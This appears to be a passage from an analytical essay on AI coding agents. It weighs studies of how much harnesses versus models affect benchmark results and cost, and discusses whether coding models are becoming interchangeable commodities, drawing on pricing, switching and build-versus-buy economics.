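On the other hand, Hong and colleagues had to remove one task from the evaluation because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that job. The newest models haven't yet gone much further. In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four others, and none met the standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

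### What result would settle the question

The claim that agents can write code to a clear specification is close to settled. If an agent solved nearly all of MirrorCode's large programs, including the private ones that models can't have memorized, little doubt would remain. But no benchmark score could show whether agents can deliver and maintain changes unaided, because benchmarks end when the tests pass.

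A randomized trial could measure how much of an engineer's work agents can complete. Several firms would take requests as customers or managers first wrote them, including the vague and mistaken ones, and randomly assign each to an agent or an engineer. Both could ask questions and revise their work after review. Reviewers wouldn't know whether an agent or an engineer had written a change. The firms would record how many minutes people spent on each request, then follow every merged change for at least six months, counting the bugs it caused and the times somebody had to undo it.

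The trial would need to be much larger than the tests so far, such as Real-SWE, which has ten tasks. Suppose reviewers accept 68% of the engineers' changes, as in METR's study, and the agents' true rate is 58%. The firms would need about 360 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard.

If the agents' changes were accepted as often and caused no more trouble, with people spending only a few minutes on each, agents could deliver software unaided in those firms. If they did as well only after people had spent hours clarifying requests and checking results, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that the work around the code remains. The failures would also help show whether the model or the harness needs improving. An agent that overlooks yearly plans despite having the price list needs a better model, while one that never had access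 to the list needs a better harness.

The main difficulty is that METR's horizon doubles nearly twice in six months, so by the end of the trial the firms would be using much better agents than the ones they had tested. They could partly solve this by keeping the requests private and giving the same ones to each new model, but they would still have to wait six months to see which changes lasted.

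## How much the harness changes results when the model stays the same

Several studies in 2026 measured how much a harness contributes by changing only the harness and keeping the model and tasks the same. With a capable model and plenty of room in its context window, switching between well-made harnesses usually changed the pass rate by only a few points, about as much as rerunning the same harness. The harness mattered much more when context was scarce, the model was small, or the model handled the harness's tools badly. The choice of harness also changed the cost of the work.

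### Why an 8-point gap can be chance

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses ("scaffold" is another word for harness). They drew 50 command-line tasks at random from a public benchmark and ran each model in each harness once per task, for a total of 300 trials. They calculated tokens per solved task by dividing the tokens an agent used on all 50 tasks, including those it failed, by the number it solved.

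| Harness | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |

The largest gap in pass rates is 8 points, which chance alone could produce. If an agent has a probability *p* of solving each of *n* tasks, the standard error of its pass rate (the typical size of the random error) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 50 tasks and a 50% pass rate, that is √(0.25/50) = 0.071, or about 7 points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error of √2 × 7.1 = 10 points, so two identical agents would differ by 8 points or more about four times in ten.

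Giving both harnesses the same tasks reduces this noise, because tasks that both solve or both fail don't affect the gap. If *d* is the share of tasks with different outcomes, the standard error of the difference is about √(*d*/*n*). When outcomes differ on 13% of 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.13/50) = 0.051, or 5 points. An 8-point gap could still be chance. For example, one harness might solve five tasks that the other fails, and fail one that the other solves. If a fair coin decided which harness solved each of those six tasks, the split would be at least this uneven 22% of the time.

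Vats and Golev compared the harnesses task by task, and the 95% interval for their largest gap runs from exactly zero to 18 points. They made six comparisons, so one borderline result isn't surprising. In their breakdown of failures, Goose with MiniMax also solved two fewer tasks than its pass rate implies, a difference of 4 points on 50 tasks.

Using more tasks reduces the random variation in scores but doesn't remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points from run to run with nothing changed, so a 2-point gain that a vendor advertises from one run may be only luck.

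### Comparing a harness swap with a rerun

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) used the variation between reruns as a baseline for judging differences between harnesses. They ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line and never trims the session record. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each of which would take a person at least an hour, and four models also attempted 447 of the easier ones. Liu and Han counted how often a task passed in one run and failed in another.

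| What differed between two runs of the 45 hard tasks | Tasks with a different outcome (median) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

No harness was consistently ahead. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in three runs of Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2), even though Claude Code is much more complex.

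The reruns also prevented a false discovery. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a gap that would be significant on a standard test. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

There were real exceptions, but they favored different harnesses. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set. OpenCode ended 34 attempts when the model's response hit a length limit, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code prompted the model to continue instead. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. A firm that chose its harness based on either result could easily choose the wrong one for a different model.

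The study can't rule out small effects, since one run on 445 tasks reliably detects only differences of about 5 points. SWE-bench Verified has also become easy for the best models. Opus 5.5 passed 93% to 95% of the larger set, so a better harness could raise its score only slightly.

More elaborate harnesses don't seem to help with harder work either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of successive requests, using mini-SWE-agent and three more elaborate harnesses. None of the three raised any model's success rate, and they clearly lowered it in five of twelve comparisons.

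These results count against Osmani's claim that a decent model in a great harness beats a great model in a bad one, unless the bad harness is very bad. Liu and Han cite another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, in which scores differed by up to 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and by up to 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed.

### When the context window is small

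*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found a much larger effect with a limit on how much text the model could take in. It compared two configurations of one harness, using the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The basic version sent the model the whole record in every round and stopped when the record no longer fit. The other version shortened old tool results as the context window filled, keeping the beginning and end of each. It also told the model to try something else when it kept repeating a failed command, and blocked a few predictable mistakes.

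| Context window (tokens) | Solved by the basic version | Solved by the version that trims |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

In the smallest context window, 34 tasks were solvable only with trimming and 5 only without it. Lewis ran each version once, but chance would almost never produce such a lopsided split. The same settings also helped three other models, raising Devstral, for example, from 22 solved tasks to 53. With the largest window, trimming no longer helped.

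A window of 20,480 tokens is tiny by current standards. At 1,000 tokens a round, the record fills it after 20 rounds. Claude Code's built-in instructions and tool descriptions would take up about four-fifths of it before the model had read any code. A firm might face such limits if it ran small models on its own machines, as Lewis did, but usually not if it rented a leading model. Very long jobs may be an exception, because an agent that works for days can fill a large window too. None of these studies includes jobs that long.

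The basic version is also a weak comparison, because most commercial harnesses already trim or summarize the record. So the experiment is good evidence that a harness needs some way to manage scarce context, but not that one product's method is better than another's. Some of the gain came from doing more work, since the trimming version could continue after the basic version ran out of context, and took about twice as many turns.

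### Small models and unfamiliar tools

*What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (Zarzycki, November 2026) reports on four small open-weight models in five harnesses. Each model has 20 to 32 billion parameters and uses fewer than 4 billion of them at a time. The table shows how many of the same 413 issues each combination of model and harness solved.

| Model | Codex CLI | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | DeepSeek's harness |
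|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 61 | 67 | 63 | 102 | 101 |
| Nemotron-Nano-3 | 14 | 14 | 89 | 79 | 34 |
| gpt-oss | 66 | 20 | 2 | 59 | 40 |
| Gemma-4 | 66 | 57 | 94 | 49 | 61 |

Even the ranking of the models depends on the harness. Nemotron solves more issues than Qwen in mini-SWE-agent but fewer in SWE-agent. Nemotron was trained on recordings of agents working in both harnesses, which probably explains why it solved so many more issues in them than in Codex CLI or OpenCode.

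The gpt-oss model solved only two issues in mini-SWE-agent, which accepts a command only if it appears in the model's visible reply. In some rounds gpt-oss produced reasoning but no visible reply, so the harness had nothing to run. Codex CLI's prompt instructed models to edit files with a tool that was usually missing from the list of available tools. After the harness rejected the first call, gpt-oss called the missing tool again in 91.5% of the cases Zarzycki examined, and Qwen in only 7.7%. Most of the gpt-oss runs eventually edited files another way, and the model still got its best score in Codex CLI.

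Zarzycki kept one run for each combination and issue, so the smaller differences may be noise, though chance can't explain the difference between 2 and 66. Qwen solved almost the same number of issues in SWE-agent and DeepSeek's harness, but the outcomes differed on 75 of 411 issues, or 18%. Without reruns, we can't tell how many of those 75 would have differed between two runs in the same harness.

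Other studies also find that weaker models depend more on the harness. *HarnessX* (2026) reports that weaker models gained more when a program revised their harnesses. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) adapted harnesses to particular models for security tasks. One small model's success rate rose by 24.5 points with a harness built for another small model, and by 32.2 points with its own. The borrowed harness lowered a third model's success rate by 12.2 points.

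Most of the large effects arose when the model couldn't act or continue because its context window filled up, the harness abandoned a cut-off response, or the model called a tool it didn't have. A capable model with a working command line and enough context can usually get around such obstacles, which would explain why mini-SWE-agent performs about as well as Claude Code. *Self-Harness* (2026) is a partial counterexample. Automatic revisions to the harness raised the score of GLM-5, a larger model, from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that span several apps. The paper's models also improved on tasks that weren't used to revise the harness. But such a big gain suggests that the original harness was poorly suited to the task.

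### What the harness does to cost

Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but the Goose figure looks too low to be a full count. With Qwen, Goose solved 24 of 50 tasks at about 28,000 tokens per solved task, or roughly 675,000 tokens in total. At its average of 18 turns per task, that is only about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. Liu and Han found that even mini-SWE-agent's instructions and tool description take 800 tokens per turn.

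Goose reports its tokens differently from the other two harnesses. Vats and Golev think the ratio still holds because Goose reports a total, but that total probably leaves out most of the repeated input. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller difference on another set of tasks, where OpenCode used about a third more tokens per task than Goose and cost slightly less.

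Liu and Han recorded costs more carefully and found that the cost difference between harnesses depended on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost three to four times as much. A solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks the model solved.

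Part of a harness's token use comes from text it repeats in every round. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take 16,600 tokens, which adds up to 1.66 million over 100 rounds, compared with 80,000 for mini-SWE-agent. But a harness that repeats less text can still use more tokens overall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses because it never trims the record of earlier steps. Token ratios also overstate differences in cost when providers discount repeated input. DeepSeek charges about 3% of its normal price for repeated input, while the maker of GLM charges about 29%.

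Some harnesses raise scores by using more computing. *Harness^2* (2026) describes one that scored 7.4 points higher than OpenCode on coding tasks. A fair comparison would give OpenCode the same computing budget.

### Where the larger numbers come from

People who think the harness matters more than the model often cite much bigger gaps. Greyling's *Agent = Model + Harness* reports one of 23.8 points across six harnesses, from the first version of Harness-Bench, which had 106 tasks and eight models. Yao and colleagues have since expanded the benchmark to 300 tasks, ten models and seven harnesses, and the gap is now 6.6 points. The top five harnesses are within one point of each other.

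For nine of the ten models, the gap between the best and worst harness on general tasks was 5.0 to 9.5 points. These gaps exaggerate the harness's effect, because Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, and the best and worst of seven scores differ partly by chance. If reruns vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, seven identical harnesses would typically span about 4 points. The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 25.9 in Goose and 65.1 in OpenCode, a gap far too large to be chance. The 23.8-point figure is therefore not a sound general estimate, but a bad match between model and harness can lower a score by even more than that.

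*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared five harnesses on one fixed model and found a 27.4-point gap. The gap is too large to be rerun noise, but at least part of it could reflect how well the researchers connected each harness to the benchmark, rather than how good the harnesses are. Liu and Han point out that one of the harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that connects a harness to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a full one.

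*Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) reports that LangChain's agent moved up a leaderboard by raising its score on 89 tasks from 52.8% to 66.5%, using GPT-5.2-Codex throughout. The gain of 12 tasks is probably more than chance. But the team studied the agent's failures on those 89 tasks, changed the harness, and tested it on the same tasks again. Some of the changes, such as warnings about the time limit and a reminder that automated tests would score the result, suit a test better than ordinary work. The team also adjusted how much the model reasoned at each stage. The agent scored 53.9% when the model ran at the highest reasoning setting throughout, and 63.6% one setting lower. Trivedy gives no score for new tasks, so the gain a firm could expect is unknown.

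*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) opens with the claim that a harness can change performance sixfold. The paper cites another benchmark, SWE-bench Mobile, but doesn't give the underlying pass rates. A sixfold rise could be from 2% to 12% or from 10% to 60%, and a firm would care far more about the second. The ratio alone can't establish the paper's conclusion that the harness "often matters as much as the model itself."

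Public leaderboards are also weak evidence because each entrant chooses its own setup. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the 89 tasks LangChain used, Lee and colleagues list scores from 58.0% in Claude Code to 81.8% in ForgeCode, but they couldn't reproduce the ForgeCode score from its public code. Another harness, Terminus-KIRA, scores 74.7% on the leaderboard but only 64.4% as the starting point in their own search log, with the same model and nominally the same harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a similarly wide range for GPT-5, from 33.9% to 49.6%, and treats it as an observation, not a controlled test.

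### What a firm would have to test for itself

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) comes closest to the comparison a firm needs. Arjmandi used 61 tasks from his company's private code and 19 recent programming contest problems, and ran each combination of model and harness on them twice. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's own harness and 50.0% in LangChain's, which works with any company's models. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in LangChain's. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, although the interval for Opus is wide enough to include a gap of several points.

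This is some evidence against the idea that a model works much better in the harness its maker trained it with. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which had models improve other agents' harnesses, also found no consistent advantage for the makers' own harnesses. But Arjmandi's average combines opposite effects. In Anthropic's harness, Opus did 9 points worse on the company's code and 24 points better on the contest problems. Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the data, so somebody needs to repeat the test before a firm relies on the result.

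LangChain's harness cost an estimated 1.2 times as much per solved task with GPT-5.5 and 1.3 to 1.6 times as much with Opus, though missing records could reverse the Opus result. Arjmandi first published ratios of 1.8 and 2.6 but withdrew them after finding that his software had counted some repeated input twice.

All these comparisons test inner harnesses and leave out most of the outer harness, which is the documents, checks and review rules that a firm adds. Benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring the outer harness's value. For example, the check that stops web pages from reading prices directly would add nothing to a benchmark score, because a page with its own copy of the upgrade formula still passes the tests. The check helps months later, when somebody corrects the formula and has only one copy to change.

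A firm could measure this by giving an agent the same real requests with and without the firm's documents, checks and review rules. The requests should have arrived after the firm wrote those rules, because rules written later might contain the answers. The firm should run each version more than once to see how much the results vary between identical runs. The rest could follow the design of the trial comparing agents with engineers, with blind review and six months of follow-up, and the firm would also record the cost of the tokens.

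The number of requests limits what the firm could learn. With 100 requests and different outcomes on 13% of them, the standard error of the difference is √(0.13/100) = 3.6 points. A test detects a difference four times in five only if it is about 2.8 times the standard error, so a single pair of runs would reliably reveal only effects of about 10 points or more. More runs would reduce the noise from the agent, but not the chance that those 100 requests are unusual.

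Running the whole comparison with an older and a newer model would also test Noam Brown's prediction that better models will make harness work unnecessary. If the firm's rules helped the older model but not the newer one, he would be right about those rules. If they helped both equally, the firm would have good reason to keep maintaining them. Removing the documents, checks and review rules one at a time would then show which were worth the effort.

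## Whether coding models are becoming interchangeable

In Liu and Han's tests, swapping the model changed the outcome on twice as many hard tasks as swapping the harness did. But two models that fail on different tasks can still be worth the same to a buyer.

If coding models were a commodity, competing models would do a firm's work about equally well, the firm could switch suppliers easily, and competition would push the price down to roughly what it costs to run the model. At the end of 2026, firms can switch fairly easily and older levels of ability have become cheap, but the best models still sell at a large premium.

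### How close the rivals are

The obvious cheap substitutes for closed models, which companies only rent out, are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on an index that covers several years of models. By this measure, the best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

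Open-weight models are keeping pace with the leading models but not clearly gaining on them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

The true lag may also be longer, because laboratories can reach a score privately before they release a model. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. It launched a model of the same class for general use only in June, with *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Raschka's count starts from the public launch.

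Other measures put the lag at four months or more. On Epoch AI's general index, it has averaged four months since January 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which models are less likely to have seen in training. On Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which uses private code, Kimi K3 succeeded in less than half as many runs as Fable 5.1, although the benchmark's ten tasks are too few to establish the size of that gap.

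The lag hardly matters on easier work. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, concludes in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that either kind of model is good enough for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) compares nine recent models from several companies that built web applications from short specifications in the same harness. The models scored between 86% and 92% on tests of whether the applications worked. The range may be wider among models the paper didn't test, but a firm that needs a simple web application evidently has several suppliers to choose from.

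The leading closed models differ more on particular kinds of work than in general rankings, so a firm buying a model for coding can't rely on the overall ranking. GPT-6 Astra beats Fable 5.1 by two points on Epoch's general index, but Lee found Fable ahead on software. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same strength in most generations of Claude. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, gained five points on another general index but none on the coding index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

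Only two companies compete closely on very hard work. On the GDPx tasks from Kan and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, and the best model from any other company scored 10.9%. Each score has a standard error of roughly 2 to 3 points, so the top two models may be equal, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the third company's model. The tasks cover many fields besides software, so the scores are weak evidence about coding alone.

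### What has happened to prices

Anthropic cut the price of its best general model by 20% on 9 November. The new price is $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price, also a 20% cut.

In a commodity market such as flour, rivals charge similar prices, and those prices are close to the cost of production. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the median model's prices as $2 and $10. Two companies that both charge four times the median look more like a duopoly than a commodity market. Outsiders can't tell how much of the $8 is profit, because list prices don't show what a run costs the companies.

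Any fixed level of ability becomes cheap quickly. Malo and colleagues found that the cheapest run to solve at least 60% of one set of coding exercises cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. More recently, about ten weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's midrange GPT-6.2 Sol matched it on the general index at about 15% of the cost per task. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, cites estimates that the price of a given capability falls 10- to 13-fold a year. He accepts that individual models are commodities but thinks the laboratories can still profit by staying ahead.

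The cost of using the best model, however, has risen. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026), Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of repeated input by 75%. Cheaper tokens don't make a task cheaper if the model uses enough of them. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task on the general index, the most of 73 models.

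In *A Change in AI Strategy* (2026), the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz argues that models may have just become commodities. He reports that prices fell 41% while token use rose 50%, and that frontier models' share of tokens dropped from 53% in August to the mid-40s. If the two percentages cover the same sales, spending fell by about 11% (0.59 × 1.5 = 0.885). But an average price also falls when buyers switch to cheaper models, even if no seller changes its prices, and the falling share of frontier models suggests that some buyers did switch. That would mean buyers find cheaper models good enough for more of their work, but it wouldn't mean the best models have become interchangeable.

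### How easily firms switch

Large customers can switch coding models within months. The best public example is Rippling, which sells software for managing employees. In May, Anthropic's models handled 57% of the coding work of its hundreds of engineers and OpenAI's handled 16%. By late October the positions had reversed, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*, which attributes the change to OpenAI's lower prices. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s Margin, OpenAI’s Opportunity*, adds that OpenAI gave discounts to the coding company Replit, the training company DataCamp and an American bank.

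Messer (2026) reports in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* that the share of enterprises running three or more model families rose from 68% to 81%. This is weaker evidence that models are interchangeable than it looks, because a firm that uses one model for code and another for contracts isn't treating them as substitutes.

Some American firms have moved to cheaper Chinese models. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report, covered by The Record, that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. It said firms choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough. But it warned that removing them later would take years, which suggests that changing models is not always simple. A firm that has adapted a model to its own data and runs it on its own machines has more to undo than one that pays to use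 a model hosted by someone else.

Enterprise spending on AI coding is still concentrated in two companies, which take 70% of this year's $34 billion, and the leader is pulling further ahead (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). This doesn't contradict the Rippling case, because buyers can switch between two sellers without either becoming cheap, but it is evidence against the idea that any capable model will do.

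Much of the remaining price premium for the best models comes from hard tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable 5.2 no better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but well worth using on difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic recommends Opus for most tasks and smaller models for simple, high-volume work. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, the premium persists because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, even though open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it.

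### What an accepted change costs

Whether a cheap model is a good substitute also depends on what its failures cost. Suppose each attempt at a change costs *p* to run and *r* to review, and reviewers accept a share *q* of attempts. It takes 1/*q* attempts on average to get an accepted change, so

cost per accepted change = (p + r) / q

Suppose a review takes half an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, so it costs $50. A cheap model costs $2 a run and reviewers accept half of its changes, while an expensive model costs $25 a run and they accept 80%. Each accepted change would cost (2 + 50)/0.5 = $104 with the cheap model and (25 + 50)/0.8 = $93.75 with the expensive one, even though the expensive model costs more than 12 times as much to run.

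| Cost of one review | Cheap model, per accepted change | Expensive model, per accepted change |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4.00 | $31.25 |
| $10 | $24.00 | $43.75 |
| $36.33 | $76.67 | $76.67 |
| $50 | $104.00 | $93.75 |
| $100 | $204.00 | $156.25 |

The cheap model is the better choice whenever a review costs less than about $36. With $50 reviews, it would also be the better choice if reviewers accepted more than 55.5% of its changes, so a small improvement would reverse the result. The acceptance rates here are invented, but the costs are plausible. Fable 5.2's $26.54 per index task is close to the assumed $25, though those tasks aren't pull requests. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a Google study in which developers spent about an hour of active work getting each change through review, which would cost $100 at the same wage.

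The formula assumes that somebody reviews every attempt. A firm with good automated tests can reject many failed attempts before anyone reads them. If the tests caught every bad change and passed every good one, the firm would pay for only one review per accepted change. Each accepted change would then cost *p*/*q* + *r*, or $54 with the cheap model and $81.25 with the expensive one. Real tests miss many bad changes, and METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. But the calculation shows how a better outer harness can make a cheap model a closer substitute for an expensive one.

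It also assumes that retries are independent, which is often false. Suppose the cheap model always solves half of the firm's requests and never solves the others. Retrying the others is useless, so the firm tries the cheap model once on each request and passes its failures to the expensive one. If the expensive model solves every request the cheap one can and 60% of the rest, it still solves 80% overall. Each request then costs an average of $89.50 ($52 plus half of $75), and each accepted change costs $89.50/0.8 = $111.88. Using only the expensive model is still cheaper, at $93.75 per accepted change. Trying the cheap one first saves money only if a review costs less than $21.

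The formula also leaves out bad changes that reviewers accept. Without review, the cheap model saves $27.25 per change. That saving would be gone if the cheap model caused a $1,000 problem in 3 more of every 100 changes than the expensive model did.

The same calculation gives the most that a model seller can charge. The cheap model costs $104 per accepted change, so a firm would pay up to $33.20 per run for the expensive one, because (33.20 + 50)/0.8 = 104. If the cheap model's acceptance rate rose from 50% to 70%, that limit would drop to $9.43. The cheap model would hold the price down even if the firm never used it. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models in general "don't need to win market share to set the price."

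### Who would keep the profit

If competition cut the price of the expensive run from $25 to $5 with no loss of quality, the cost of each accepted change would fall by $25, from $93.75 to $68.75.

The usual argument about who gains comes from the economist David Teece, whom Malo and colleagues cite. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), Teece asked why inventors often earn less than the firms that imitate them. Making money from an invention also requires complementary assets, such as manufacturing, distribution and service. When rivals can easily copy the invention, the profit tends to go to whoever controls those that are hard to obtain. The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner but lost the market to competitors, including General Electric, which already knew how to sell and service hospital equipment.

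The complement has to be scarce as well as necessary. Every coding agent needs electricity, but a harness maker can buy it from many suppliers, so none of them will collect the $25.

| Who could keep the gain | What would have to be scarce | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model seller | Ability that rivals take months to match | The two leaders charge four times the median price, but large customers get discounts |
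| Harness maker | A better harness, or users who won't leave | Good harnesses give similar pass rates, and rivals can copy them |
| Software vendor | Trust, data, service or links to other systems | Buyers still purchase most of their software from vendors |
| Employer | Checks, records and knowledge of its own business | The outer harness is hard to copy, and employers can play model sellers off against each other |
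| Customer of the software | Nothing, because competing vendors lower their prices | No good data yet |

The employer is well placed to keep the saving at first, because it pays for the model and can switch to another. It keeps the saving only while its competitors can't make the same one. If every company that sells subscriptions can repair its billing system for $25 less, competition should eventually lead them to pass much of that on to subscribers. A company with an unusually good outer harness could keep more, because its competitors can't rent one like it.

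Companies can also deliberately push down the price of another company's product. Meta introduced a closed model, Muse Wonder, in October and released the weights of another, Muse Spark Open, three days later. Patience points out that Meta makes no money directly from either. Free models help a company that earns its money elsewhere, and they limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge.

### Models sold with their own harnesses

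If models are becoming easier to replace, their makers have a reason to sell them with products that are harder to replace. OpenAI sells its models directly to developers and also through Codex and its ChatGPT work product, which limit how much subscribers can use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises that the new models get more done within those limits. A subscriber who pays a flat fee has less reason to compare the cost of each task, and switching models may mean learning a new tool and paying for a second plan.

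OpenAI also improves the model and the harness together. It updated Codex when it released GPT-6 Astra, and the combination finished web-browsing tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Competitors using another harness would get only part of that improvement. Yet on launch day OpenAI also supplied the model to Cognition for its rival agent, Devin. OpenAI evidently expects to earn more by selling the model widely than by keeping it for Codex.

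Owning the harness also gives a laboratory data about which changes engineers accept, correct or undo, and it can train on those data where its customers allow it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that learning from users' feedback could be the first technical area where closed laboratories dominate open ones. Tunguz advises laboratories to control the interface, and even to resell other companies' models so they can learn which model suits which request.

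SpaceX, which absorbed the model developer xAI in February 2026, has bought Cursor. By December it had renamed the tool Grok Build after its own model, DevOps.com reported. The purchase fits Teece's argument, because it gave a model maker an established harness with users and a record of their work. But it doesn't show that models have become interchangeable. Elon Musk said in November that the forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, and a company with a weaker model especially needs a product that can steer users toward that model. Better evidence would come if SpaceX made Grok the only choice, because Cursor's users would then have to decide whether to stay with the harness or leave for tools that offer Claude.

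### Customers who build instead of buying

Cheap models also let a software vendor's customers compete with it by building the software themselves. Malo and colleagues compare the full cost of buying software with that of building it. Buying includes the subscription, administration, connecting the product to other systems, and the difficulty of leaving later. Building includes writing and checking the software, moving data, hosting, maintenance, and the expected cost of failures.

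Suppose a department of 30 people pays $15 each per month for a screen recorder, or $16,200 over three years. It could build one with 40 accepted changes at $93.75 each, for $3,750. Hosting at $50 a month adds $1,800, and three hours of maintenance a month at $100 an hour adds $10,800. The total is $16,350, slightly more than the subscription. Even if agents wrote the code for free, building would be only $3,600 cheaper than subscribing. Halving the maintenance would cut the cost of building by $5,400.

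Some firms seem to have begun building software instead of buying it. In a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, 32% reported that their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because its own staff could make an equivalent with coding agents. The skipped purchase could be one small tool at a company that buys hundreds, and the survey didn't measure how much money was involved or whether the replacements worked. Among 13,338 developers who build software in-house, only 18.6% told Stack Overflow they were replacing a paid vendor. Most were writing small scripts or tools for their own teams.

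US figures show no shift from buying software to building it in-house. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of private software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. The in-house share could fail to reflect a real change, because the government values in-house software by what firms pay their developers. If the same developers build twice as much for the same pay, the measured value doesn't change.

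Malo and colleagues' most striking case is the Craft suite, an open-source attempt to recreate 12 well-known programs, including Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD. Its contributors and their agents produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. According to the project's own plans, the typical application is 50% ready for real work. Customers of commercial vendors pay partly for a finished product and partly for support when it breaks. Malo and colleagues expect narrow tools such as screen recorders and PDF editors to face this competition first. They also suggest that vendors may have to lower prices before they lose many sales, because customers can credibly threaten to build their own software.

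### Price and switching data that would settle the question

List prices can't settle whether models are commodities, because large customers get discounts and sellers' costs are private. Researchers would need to know what firms pay per accepted change and what each run costs the seller. If models of equal quality, including the leading ones, sold for only slightly more than they cost to run, the commodity argument would be right. Researchers would have to leave out training costs, because another customer request doesn't add to them.

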